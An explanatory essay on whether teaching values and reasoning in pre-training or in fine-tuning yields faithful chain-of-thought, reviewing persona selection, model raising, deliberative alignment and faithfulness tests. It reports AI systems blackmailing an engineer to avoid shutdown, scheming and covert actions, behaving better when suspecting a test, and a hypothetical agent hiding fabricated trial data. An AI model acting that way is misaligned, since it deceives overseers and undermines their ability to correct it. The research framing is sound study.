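# Instilling Reasoning and Values in Pre-training or Fine-tuning: Effects on Faithful Chain-of-Thought

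## What is being compared: training stages, values and written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, and only later to answer questions, refuse some requests, work through problems in writing and behave like an assistant with a recognisable character. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) attribute this order to the weakness of early models, which led developers to work on capability first and add value training later as a repair. They want to instil values from the first token of training. Other researchers defend later training, and some think that what a training stage rewards matters more than when it happens.

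Experiments can in principle settle who is right, but "values" and "faithful reasoning" have several meanings in the literature, and "early" is a matter of degree.

### How a language model is made

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model reads a huge body of text and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers written together as θ, to lower this loss:

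$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gave $x_t$ a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true or kind, so a model predicting a swindler's letter gets the lowest loss by writing as the swindler would. A model trained this way, called a base model, can therefore simulate many different speakers. A consistent simulated speaker with its own traits and values is called a persona.

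Mid-training keeps the pre-training loss but shifts the data towards mathematics, code, long documents and other selected material. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the final 10 per cent of base-model training.

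Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives an objective nearly identical to the one above, except that the sum runs only over the tokens of the response, given the user's instruction. Many developers then use preference optimisation, in which they supply pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a scoring program or judge gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models, by running RL separately in five domains, such as web search and tool use,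 then merging the resulting models into one.

The training stages differ greatly in size. Unusually exact figures are available for Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the tokens and processor time (GPU-hours) used in each final run. The shares below follow from its figures for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

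| Stage | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 trillion | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| Mid-training, with long-context training | 150 billion | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.7 billion | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Preference optimisation | – | – | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.7 billion | 0.1% | 3.8% |

RL used about a seventeenth as many tokens as mid-training but took as much processor time, because the model must first write out its attempts. For these reasoning models, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

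Other developers divide the training data differently. The K2 flagship had 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training (roughly 87 per cent), about 1.9 trillion of mid-training (11 per cent) and 330 billion of SFT (2 per cent). For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion for the same stages, which puts mid-training at 28 per cent. Pre-training has most of the data in both cases, but "the last tenth" is only a rule of thumb for what follows it.

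### What counts as a value, and as a reasoning habit

Here, a model has a value when its choices show a stable pattern across situations that differ in most other respects. An honest model, for example, tells the truth to a customer, a regulator and its own developer, including when doing so has a downside. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings or convictions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in a model's subjective judgments across diverse contexts.

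Zhang and colleagues found that two well-known models gave inconsistent answers on more than half the queries in a subjective task, even with randomness set low, so they treat a value as a distribution of answers and put 150,000 queries to each model. Measured values also vary with the writing task, which is a harder problem. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same pairwise choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories held, but finer rankings changed, and the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another (such as lives in one region against lives in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A value measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, which matters for any claim that a training method gives a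 model "deep" values.

Researchers can't reliably determine a model's values just by asking it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models reported in a questionnaire with the actions they chose in realistic scenarios, and found only a weak correspondence, as it also did for humans.

A base model has no single speaker whose values anyone could measure, so Tice and colleagues instead estimate its "alignment prior", the distribution over good and bad behaviours that it draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. They use 4,174 scenarios that each offer two described actions. This is a reasonable measure for a base model, though choosing an action from a description is much easier than taking that action in the middle of a long task.

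A reasoning habit is a step that a model regularly uses to work through problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that has failed) and splitting a problem into subgoals. An experimenter can count how often a model uses these steps when a problem calls for them, and test whether its success depends on them. Such habits can serve good or bad goals.

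### Chain-of-thought and faithfulness

A model's chain-of-thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get √169 = 13, adds 5, 12 and 13, and answers 30.

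Did those lines produce the answer? Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer or action. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make this causal. Call the prompt P, the chain-of-thought C and the answer A. In the faithful case, influence runs from P to C to A, with no shortcut from P straight to A. They break this into separate requirements:

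- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. Formally, the uncertainty about A given C, written $H(A \mid C)$, is low.
- Completeness: once C is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. A hint in the prompt that changes the answer and never appears in the reasoning breaks this condition.
- Necessity: changing C changes A. Reading transcripts cannot establish this; someone has to intervene on the reasoning and watch the answer.

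*CASE* (2026) makes the "no shortcut" rule absolute, so that the instruction may affect the answer only through the written reasoning. Under that rule, a model that copies a customer's name from the prompt into its reply without mentioning the name in its reasoning counts as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues require only that the text identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision; it may leave out the rest. This looser standard is the sensible one for judging whether values govern an action. It also suggests a practical check, which *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes as changing the factor identified as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

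Faithful reasoning can be wrong. Suppose the model miscalculates the third side as 16, adds 5, 12 and 16, and answers 33. The answer is wrong, but the written steps show how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model writes 16, silently uses 13 later, and answers 30, which is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps. Some definitions of faithfulness also require correctness. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be both procedurally correct and causally tied to the answer. Under that definition, an accurate account of a mistaken calculation counts as unfaithful, just as a made-up explanation does.

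Reasoning is plausible if it seems sensible to a reader. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final yes-or-no answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. When they pushed that activity towards the wrong answer, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. The models were small and the questions short, and prediction was weakest on logic puzzles, where writing out the steps helped most. Still, a model can easily produce a plausible argument for an answer that is already fixed.

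How useful written reasoning is to a monitor, a person or second model that reads it to catch bad behaviour, depends on the monitor as well as the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some security analyses, along with the code and the reference answers. For one model's analyses, the jury matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 53 per cent. Yet interventions inside that model had given some evidence that its stated reasoning was tied to its verdicts. A monitor can also succeed on reasoning that nobody has shown to be faithful, when the final answer alone reveals the bad behaviour.

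### One agent, four cases

Suppose a drug company asks an AI agent to prepare a clinical trial report for the regulator. In one hospital's records, the agent finds the same forty blood-pressure readings under different patients' names, so somebody has fabricated data. The agent can tell the regulator, or it can file the report without mentioning the fabrication. In either case, its written reasoning may or may not be what produced the action.

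| | The reasoning produced the action | The reasoning did not produce the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent reports the fabrication** | It writes that copied readings could hide a dangerous side effect, and reports them for that reason. | It writes the same sentences, but would have reported the data whatever it had written. |
| **The agent files the report and keeps quiet** | It writes that raising the matter would miss Friday's deadline, and files for that reason. | It writes that the repeats look like a software error. The deadline decided the matter, and the text never mentions it. |

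The actions within each row are identical, so an experimenter cannot tell the columns apart from behaviour alone, but can do so by intervening. If the experimenter replaces the passage about side effects with something bland, the agent in the top left stops reporting, while the one in the top right keeps reporting. If the experimenter removes the deadline, the agent that blamed a software error now reports the data, even though its stated excuse still applies.

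The top-right agent shows that good values do not imply faithful reasoning. It may be thoroughly honest, and might report data fabrication in a hundred different trials for a hundred different employers. It would then have the value by any behavioural test, even though its written reasoning plays no part in its decisions. The bottom-left agent reasons faithfully despite its bad values. For an overseer, it is much better than the other agent with bad values, since anyone who reads its reasoning in time can stop it. Skill at reasoning is a separate matter. An agent that mistakes a software error for fraud, says so and reports it for that reason is honest and faithful, but it has reasoned badly.

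A model's reasoning and actions may reflect the same values without the reasoning influencing the actions. Training might give the model a disposition that shapes its reasoning and, separately, its actions. The two would then agree nearly all the time because they have a common cause, even if the written reasoning had no effect. Such agreement is worth having, and an overseer could learn from it. But it would not let the overseer control the model's actions through its reasoning, and it could fail in unusual situations where the disposition affects the two differently.

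### The question, and why it is hard to isolate

The comparison is between two models trained with the same computing budget and the same material teaching honesty and careful reasoning. They differ only in whether they see that material during pre-training or post-training. The models might then differ in how often they report the fabrication, in how much their written reasoning produces the decision whether to report it, in both, or in neither.

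Most comparisons change more than the timing. If a model that read value-laden documents in pre-training behaves better than one that never read them, the documents helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have helped equally at a later stage. Write $B(c, s)$ for the rate of good behaviour after training on content $c$ at stage $s$. The effect of content is $B(c, s) - B(\text{none}, s)$, and the effect of stage is $B(c, \text{early}) - B(c, \text{late})$. Tice and colleagues tested both effects. They trained models on different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, then gave them all identical SFT and preference optimisation. Separately, they varied when the added documents appeared in base-model training. The effects of content and stage on faithfulness can be calculated in the same way.

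Holding compute constant is also difficult. For a model with $N$ parameters, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that training on a token takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations and generating one takes $2N$, so a token in RL takes about $8N$. Two runs with the same number of RL updates can therefore use quite different amounts of compute if one of them also repeats material in pre-training. The best division of compute also changes with model size. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), RL's optimal share rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28 per cent at 680 million. Tokens seen later in training also tend to change a model less, because developers usually shrink the size of each parameter update as training proceeds. In K2-Horizon's first phase of mid-training, the update size fell to a tenth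 of its peak.

Mid-training blurs the boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning because it uses the pre-training loss on data that increasingly resembles post-training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for later training. The K2 Team added records of agents performing tasks, already in chat format. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists a mid-training set that consists entirely of three collections of reasoning and post-training data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) justifies such mixing on the grounds that RL can amplify only skills the model already has to some degree, so earlier training has to supply them.

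Synthetic document training also blurs the line between pre-training and post-training. It teaches facts, values or expectations through machine-written texts that look like pre-training documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and research papers. Developers can insert these texts at nearly any point in training. Tice and colleagues produced almost 15 million of them, about 11 billion tokens, and generated most of them with models that had already been through post-training. Values taught early in this way therefore come partly from another model's post-training.

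## The case for putting thoughts and values into pre-training

When post-training begins, a model has already processed nearly all of its training text, and Aydin and colleagues think this is far too late to start on values. They argue that pre-training gives a model most of its patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values the text happened to contain, and that post-training then covers these over, which they call "putting lipstick on a pig". They point out that users can easily jailbreak leading models, getting them to do things they were trained to refuse, and that well-meant fine-tuning sometimes undoes safety training. These facts show that late value training is fragile, but not that early training would hold up better, so the case still needs a reason to expect values learned early to be more deeply ingrained.

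### Model raising

Aydin and colleagues' alternative, model raising, keeps next-token prediction but rewrites the text that the model predicts. A single narrator would run through the whole corpus. Where an ordinary model gets the bare text of *Moby-Dick*, a raised model would get "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" and then the novel. The narrator would meet facts as part of a life: a kind grandfather explains forestry and works in some lessons about stewardship, or the narrator reads about a scientist who falsified data and reflects on how each lie required another. It would also take part in conversations, as a student, a peer or a member of a family, instead of only watching other people's. (These are scripts for the model to predict. Basic language ability has to come before real dialogue.)

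The material would follow a syllabus that starts with simple definitions of honesty, moves on to historical cases of corruption, and ends with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The corpus would express one chosen set of values from the start of training, which should make the model less likely to develop "evil personas".

The argument that this would make the values hard to remove depends on using a single first-person narrator who has values. An ordinary base model can write as any of the authors it has read, so it can use its knowledge of chemistry when writing as a poisoner or as a pharmacist. A raised model would have learned every fact from the same narrator. Aydin and colleagues expect this to tie the model's skills, knowledge and values together, and they want models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values".

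This claim is much stronger than saying that raised models would behave better. If it is right, stripping out the values will damage the skills too. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a raised model and an ordinary one towards harmful behaviour and comparing how much ability each loses. The essay offers the idea as "food for thought" and contains no experiments. Three of its five authors later helped to test a version of the idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which added first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pre-training documents.

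One problem with the argument is that the raised model is still trained on *Moby-Dick*, so it still learns to write as Ahab. Framing the novel as something the narrator is reading adds a speaker to the corpus without removing the others, and anyone who can get the model to write in the other speakers' voices can still use their skills. Rewriting the documents more thoroughly would help, but it would also lose some of their content.

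### What post-training has to choose from

A better reason for starting early comes from three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what an AI assistant is like. Is it helpful, rude, manipulative? Post-training then acts as evidence. After an example in which the assistant gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, hypotheses that predicted $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. In the notation of Bayesian updating:

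$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona})$$

The persona view explains why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who quietly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made malicious personas more probable. The same code examples didn't have this effect when the prompt explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it was then just following instructions.

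The formula also shows what post-training can't do. Take the agent that finds fabricated blood-pressure readings in a clinical trial. Suppose pre-training has left two candidate assistants, one that always reports fabrication and one that reports it only when somebody is likely to check, and that the second has four times the weight of the first. If somebody might check in every post-training example, both candidates predict the same responses. The product is then the same for both, and the odds stay at four to one against the honest assistant after ten examples or ten million. A developer can change them by supplying examples on which the two differ, or by changing the weights that pre-training produces in the first place. Since nobody can anticipate every situation in which good and bad assistants would part ways, the starting weights matter. (The example is idealised. Marks and colleagues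 think the strict view, on which fine-tuning is nothing but this kind of updating, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.)

Some of what models write seems to come from stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, especially stories that show traits rare in fictional AI, such as comfort with being switched off.

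However, they would be content to add these stories in mid-training, as Anthropic has already done. Their account supports establishing the right persona before post-training, but not necessarily from the first token. The insecure-code result also counts against the case for pre-training, because if a narrow set of coding examples can shift a model towards a malicious persona, a good persona from pre-training may be just as easy to shift.

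Another argument is that a model should learn values before it becomes competent. A fully pre-trained model can already tell an obvious lie from one that nobody would notice. If human raters then penalise the lies they catch, the smallest change that satisfies them may be for the model to switch from obvious lies to subtle ones. A model that learned to prefer the truth before it could distinguish obvious lies from subtle ones could not have made this switch.

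This argument is appealing, but a model can't learn values before all competence, because it needs some concept of honesty before it can prefer honesty. That is presumably why Aydin and colleagues' syllabus starts with definitions. The argument also depends on the early preference extending to subtle lies once the model learns about them. It might, but it might equally apply only to the simple cases in the early material.

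### Metacognitive training

The case so far is about values, and Aydin and colleagues do not discuss whether a raised model's written reasoning would cause its actions. In *The Superintelligence That Cares About Us*, Henrik Westerberg (2025) proposes putting the reasoning itself into the corpus. He observes that people evaluate what they read, but that this thinking rarely appears in the text. He would have existing language models write out this thinking and interleave it with the original text, then train a new model on the result. He calls this metacognitive training.

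In his example, a passage reports a 23 per cent reduction in symptoms after eight weeks of treatment. The thought that follows is that the effect is meaningful but not dramatic, with a question about the long term and a suspicion that the result is "being presented cautiously". The next sentence of the passage says that the placebo group improved by 15 per cent. The next thought is that the real effect is only 8 points, with a question about why the writers buried this.

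Westerberg describes the change as moving from predicting text to predicting text and thinking jointly, or $P(\text{text}, \text{thinking} \mid \text{context})$. Write the passages as $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the thought after each one as $z_1, z_2, \dots$. The rules of probability then give, with everything conditional on the context:

$$\log P(\text{text}, \text{thinking}) = \sum_i \Big[ \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, z_{<i}) + \log P(z_i \mid x_{\le i}, z_{<i}) \Big]$$

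This is the ordinary pre-training objective applied to an annotated corpus. The network could stay as it is, although Westerberg calls his method an architectural shift. The second term trains the model to write thoughts like the ones in the corpus. The first trains it to predict the text that comes after thoughts, and only this term rewards the model for using them. In the example, the suspicion that the result is "being presented cautiously" makes a caveat more likely, which helps the model predict that the next sentence starts with "However".

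Every thought would open with the same seven statements, which Westerberg calls a mantra. The first is "I feel no fear" and the last is "I think from this foundation". Another is "I care deeply about every human being". In the rest, the speaker enjoys existing without needing to, believes that human experience is real, tries to be wise and likes to spread joy when asked. Text that never varies can't by itself help a model predict anything, but it could serve as a cue. If only benevolent thoughts ever follow the mantra, a model that has just written it will probably write a benevolent thought next.

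In the abstract of *The Superintelligence That Cares About Us*, Westerberg calls the declarations "the axiomatic starting point for all reasoning" and expects them to become "the bedrock of the model's cognitive processes". He writes that the design should provide "transparent reasoning" and keep the AI's character "directly observable". He doesn't explicitly claim there that the written thoughts would cause the model's actions, or would accurately report what caused them. But calling the character "observable" depends on some such claim, because reading a model's thoughts reveals its character only if those thoughts are related to what it does. The project description argues for safety on the grounds that a corpus of entirely beneficial thoughts makes misaligned thoughts statistically improbable, but this is a prediction about the model's written thoughts and doesn't establish how the model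 will act.

The work is a proposal, and its abstract reports no experiments. *Entangled Alignment* (Westerberg, 2026) describes a follow-up system in which several AI agents add a simulated reader's thoughts to existing texts. The published examples include Kafka's *Metamorphosis*.

### Earlier attempts to train on thoughts

The idea of training a model on written thoughts is older than today's reasoning models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on AI risk, announced its Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021. MIRI (2021) wanted people to write text adventures in which a "dungeon master" responds to a player, and to record the dungeon master's thinking at each step, such as who would have heard a shout in the dining hall, what the player is probably wondering, and where the tension in the plot lies. The thoughts were meant to "play an active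 role in constructing the output" rather than explain it afterwards. The test MIRI had in mind was to edit the thoughts and see whether the story changed in a sensible way. Researchers now use a similar causal test of faithfulness.

MIRI planned for one mode of the model to predict the next thought from the story so far, and for another to write the next piece of story from the story so far and that thought. It intended to retrain an existing model such as GPT-3, so the project was a precursor to training on thoughts, but not to doing so from the start. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that rely on human-readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about them quickly. He also noted that the project would not constrain how the model arrived at its thoughts internally.

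MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and another $1 million for a hundred more. It guessed that a hundred would come to 30 million words and take 20 author-years. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing: the dataset had not been produced, MIRI had found no one who could build an organisation to produce it, and the field had moved on. Olmo 3's pre-training corpus is more than a hundred thousand times larger than the planned dataset. People can't write thoughts on that scale, so the newer proposals have language models write them.

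Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, did get as far as an experiment. They trained an agent to imitate a demonstrator's thoughts as well as its actions, in a simulated grid of rooms where the agent follows instructions such as fetching a key or opening a door. The agent has two parts. One writes a thought $th_t$ from the mission $m$, the observations $o$ and its earlier thoughts. The other picks an action $a_t$ from the mission, the observations and the current thought. Training minimises

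$$\sum_t \Big[ -\alpha \log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, th_{<t}) - \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, th_t) \Big]$$

where $\pi_u$ and $\pi_l$ are the two parts and $\alpha$, which Hu and Clune set to 2, is the weight on getting the thoughts right. The part that acts also sees the mission and the observations, so it could in principle ignore the thought.

Trained on a million demonstrations, the agent learned faster than one that imitated only actions, and its final performance was better. It also outperformed a version with nearly the same architecture but no training on thoughts, so extra parameters don't explain the gain. The advantage grew on missions harder than those in training.

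Three further results bear on faithfulness. Hu and Clune measured how often the agent announced an action, such as opening a door, before taking it, and found near-perfect scores even on unfamiliar missions. This shows that the agent's thoughts and actions agreed, but they could also agree if both simply followed from the situation. Hu and Clune then halted the agent whenever its thoughts contained a forbidden plan. This prevented almost all of the forbidden behaviour, even when they forbade picking up the object the mission asked for, but it too requires only that thoughts predict actions. The best evidence came from replacing the agent's own thoughts with correct ones, which raised success to nearly perfect on even the hardest missions. Since only the thoughts had changed, the thoughts must have influenced the agent's actions.

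This is causal evidence, but from a favourable case. The demonstrator was a hand-written program, and Hu and Clune translated its internal state into English, so the thoughts in the data described the plan that produced each move. Comments that a language model adds to a human text such as *Metamorphosis* are different, because they played no part in how Kafka wrote the next sentence.

An early version of Hu and Clune's agent saw only perfect thoughts in training, so it never practised recovering from a wrong one. When it later had a wrong thought of its own, it got stuck switching back and forth between bad plans. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the demonstrator's thoughts with the agent's own during training. A corpus made up entirely of wise and caring thoughts could have the same weakness.

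### From early thoughts to faithful thoughts

Put together, these proposals suggest that if thoughts accompany everything a model ever learns, its thoughts will be faithful. The inference takes several steps.

1. Nearly every passage in pre-training comes with a written thought that evaluates it. (A design choice, which anyone with the corpus can verify.)
2. A model trained on this corpus goes on writing such thoughts when it acts, including in situations unlike any in the corpus. (Empirical.)
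3. Because the thoughts help to predict what comes next, the model learns to work through them, so that changing a thought changes what follows. (Empirical.)
4. This dependence carries over from continuing other people's documents to choosing the model's own actions. (Empirical.)
5. Post-training leaves the dependence in place, even when it rewards only results. (Empirical.)
6. Nothing important influences the action without showing up in the thought. (Empirical.)
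7. If a thought identifies the important causes of an action, and those causes work through it, then it is faithful. (A definition.)

Only the first and last claims can be settled without experiments, and including thoughts from the start of training directly guarantees only the first. The claim that the model learns to work through its thoughts most needs support. Some critics expect a model to ignore inserted thoughts altogether, and harmful documents make the problem worse. Suppose the corpus contains a swindler's letter with an annotation in the middle that condemns the fraud, and the letter then continues with another lie. A model that predicts this text well has learned that harmful text can directly follow a good thought.

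Proponents can answer that the thought and the letter come from different speakers, whereas an assistant that thinks and then acts is a single speaker. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on the fourth step, where a habit the model learned as a reader has to carry over to its own actions. Here model raising has an advantage over annotation alone, because its narrator takes part in scenes. A corpus could show the narrator reasoning and then acting on that reasoning. It would also need to show different thoughts leading to different actions in otherwise similar situations. If every thought and action is kind, the model can predict the action without using the thought.

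Persona selection doesn't settle the question either. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat their chain-of-thought as the assistant's own thinking or as a calculation that helps simulate the assistant. If models treat it as the assistant's thinking, they would expect the reasoning to stay readable, but readable reasoning isn't necessarily faithful.

They also report an experiment that casts doubt on the sixth step, in which a model's preferences affected what it wrote without any written reasoning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between an easy probability question and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. When they asked it only to continue the message, it wrote that the coin chose the probability question 88 per cent of the time and the poisoning request 1 per cent of the time. Across many such pairs of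 tasks, its base model gave each side about an even chance.

If the argument fails at the third step, early training might still produce good behaviour, but the model would be like the agent that reports the fabricated data regardless of what it wrote beforehand.

### Difficulties the proponents concede

Raising a model means committing to a set of values before training starts, and Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to specify one unambiguously. They hope to avoid the problem by teaching values through examples, much as children become decent without being able to recite the rules, though the examples also reflect somebody's choices. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces model raising to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of educating a "child machine" and notes that ethical priorities differ between cultures, legal systems and organisations. It also notes that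 model raising leaves open how anyone would inspect the values a model has absorbed, and proposes adding explicit rules that a program can check, such as ranking the protection of life above truthfulness.

Mistakes made at the start of pre-training are also harder to fix than mistakes made in post-training, because the developer has to train the model again from scratch instead of redoing a small part of the work.

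Companies also want to build many products on one base model, and a raised model might adapt badly to new roles. Aydin and colleagues reply that a product has little value if a clever prompt can turn it against its owner, and that an unaligned base model is more like "a loose gun" than a neutral platform. This argument is fair for a public chatbot, but less convincing for a novelist who needs a plausible villain or a laboratory that wants to study how bad behaviour arises.

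Pre-training corpora run to terabytes or more, and Aydin and colleagues see existing language models as the only practical way to rewrite them. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a teacher model the same size as the student would add at least a third to the compute used for pre-training if it rewrote everything. A teacher ten times larger would use more than three times as much compute as the pre-training itself. Annotation can also make the text much longer. In Westerberg's example, 21 words of text get 48 words of thought, and the mantra would add another 84. Developers could annotate less, but then thoughts would no longer accompany everything the model learns.

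The teacher would also be a "lipstick-on-a-pig" model, with values that came from post-training. Aydin and colleagues don't think this rules out the approach, because jailbreaks need a malicious user and none would be present while the teacher rewrote documents. That argument covers attacks but not faults the teacher shows unprompted, such as flattery or a habit of making up reasons. A student that learned everything from such a teacher would have those faults too, from the start of its training.

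## The case for teaching values and their reasons after pre-training

The simplest argument for teaching values after pre-training is that changing them takes less compute. A developer can correct the data and repeat only the later stages, which took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours used to train the Olmo 3 reasoning model. The dataset can also be small. One of Anthropic's most effective value datasets has 3 million tokens, about a two-millionth of Olmo 3's pre-training corpus, and one person could read it in about a month.

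Developers want to be able to revise a model's values cheaply because they expect to get some of them wrong. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith warn that parts of their thinking will probably "look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has changed substantially since 2024, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a process for modifying individual elements of it. The obvious objection is that an attacker can also remove these values cheaply. This is a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, but less serious when the developer controls all fine-tuning.

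Late training can also focus on the situations in which a model acts, and developers often learn which situations matter only when a finished model misbehaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat. This had been enough while people used the models as chatbots, but in tests where they worked as agents with access to email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic later experimented with adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to its chat-based RL tasks. This produced a small but significant improvement in agentic tests, even though the tools were of no use in the chat tasks.

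Askell and Carlsmith try to explain their rules, partly because they think unexplained ones generalise badly. Suppose training teaches a model always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the user, and act accordingly in other situations. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies such side effects across 66 values from developers' documents. The model's internal activity while applying a value was a significantly better predictor than the value's wording of how training on that value would change other behaviour. Developers therefore can't rely on a rule's wording to predict what else a model will learn from it. Explaining the rule is one way to influence what the model learns, and a model that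 has finished pre-training knows enough to understand the explanation.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a model written rules together with the habit of reasoning about them. Earlier methods used such rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI used the new method for its o-series reasoning models, in four steps:

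1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Place the relevant safety policy in front of each prompt, and have the model write a chain-of-thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which can read the policy, filters out poor examples.
3. Delete the policy from the examples that remain, and fine-tune the model on them.
4. Run RL, with the policy-reading model supplying part of the reward.

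The deletion is what makes the model learn the policy. Write $s$ for the policy, $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. Leaving the filter aside, fine-tuning minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim P(\cdot \mid s,\,x)}\big[\log P_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big]$$

The examples come from a model that could see $s$, but the model in training sees only $x$, so it lowers its loss by learning to recall the policy and reason from it unprompted. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a letter-substitution code how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. o1 decodes the request, recalls that its policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refuses. Compared with the earlier GPT-4o, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests.

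Knowing a policy may not amount to having good values. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that deliberative alignment helps an AI that already means well to avoid mistakes within a written framework, but would help a badly motivated one to do the wrong thing. Reasoning doesn't automatically bring behaviour into line with values either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), responses written with explicit reasoning matched the model's stated values slightly less well than those written without it.

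OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, later tried the method on a harder problem. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about a policy that forbids covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. On prompts based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent.

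Some of the improvement may have come from the models suspecting that they were being tested. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the rate at which o3 wrote about this possibility rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent after the training. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "This might be an alignment test" into a model's reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions, and when they removed such sentences it took more. This is causal evidence that the written reasoning affected what these models did. But the edited sentences were about the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the passages quoting the policy had the same effect.

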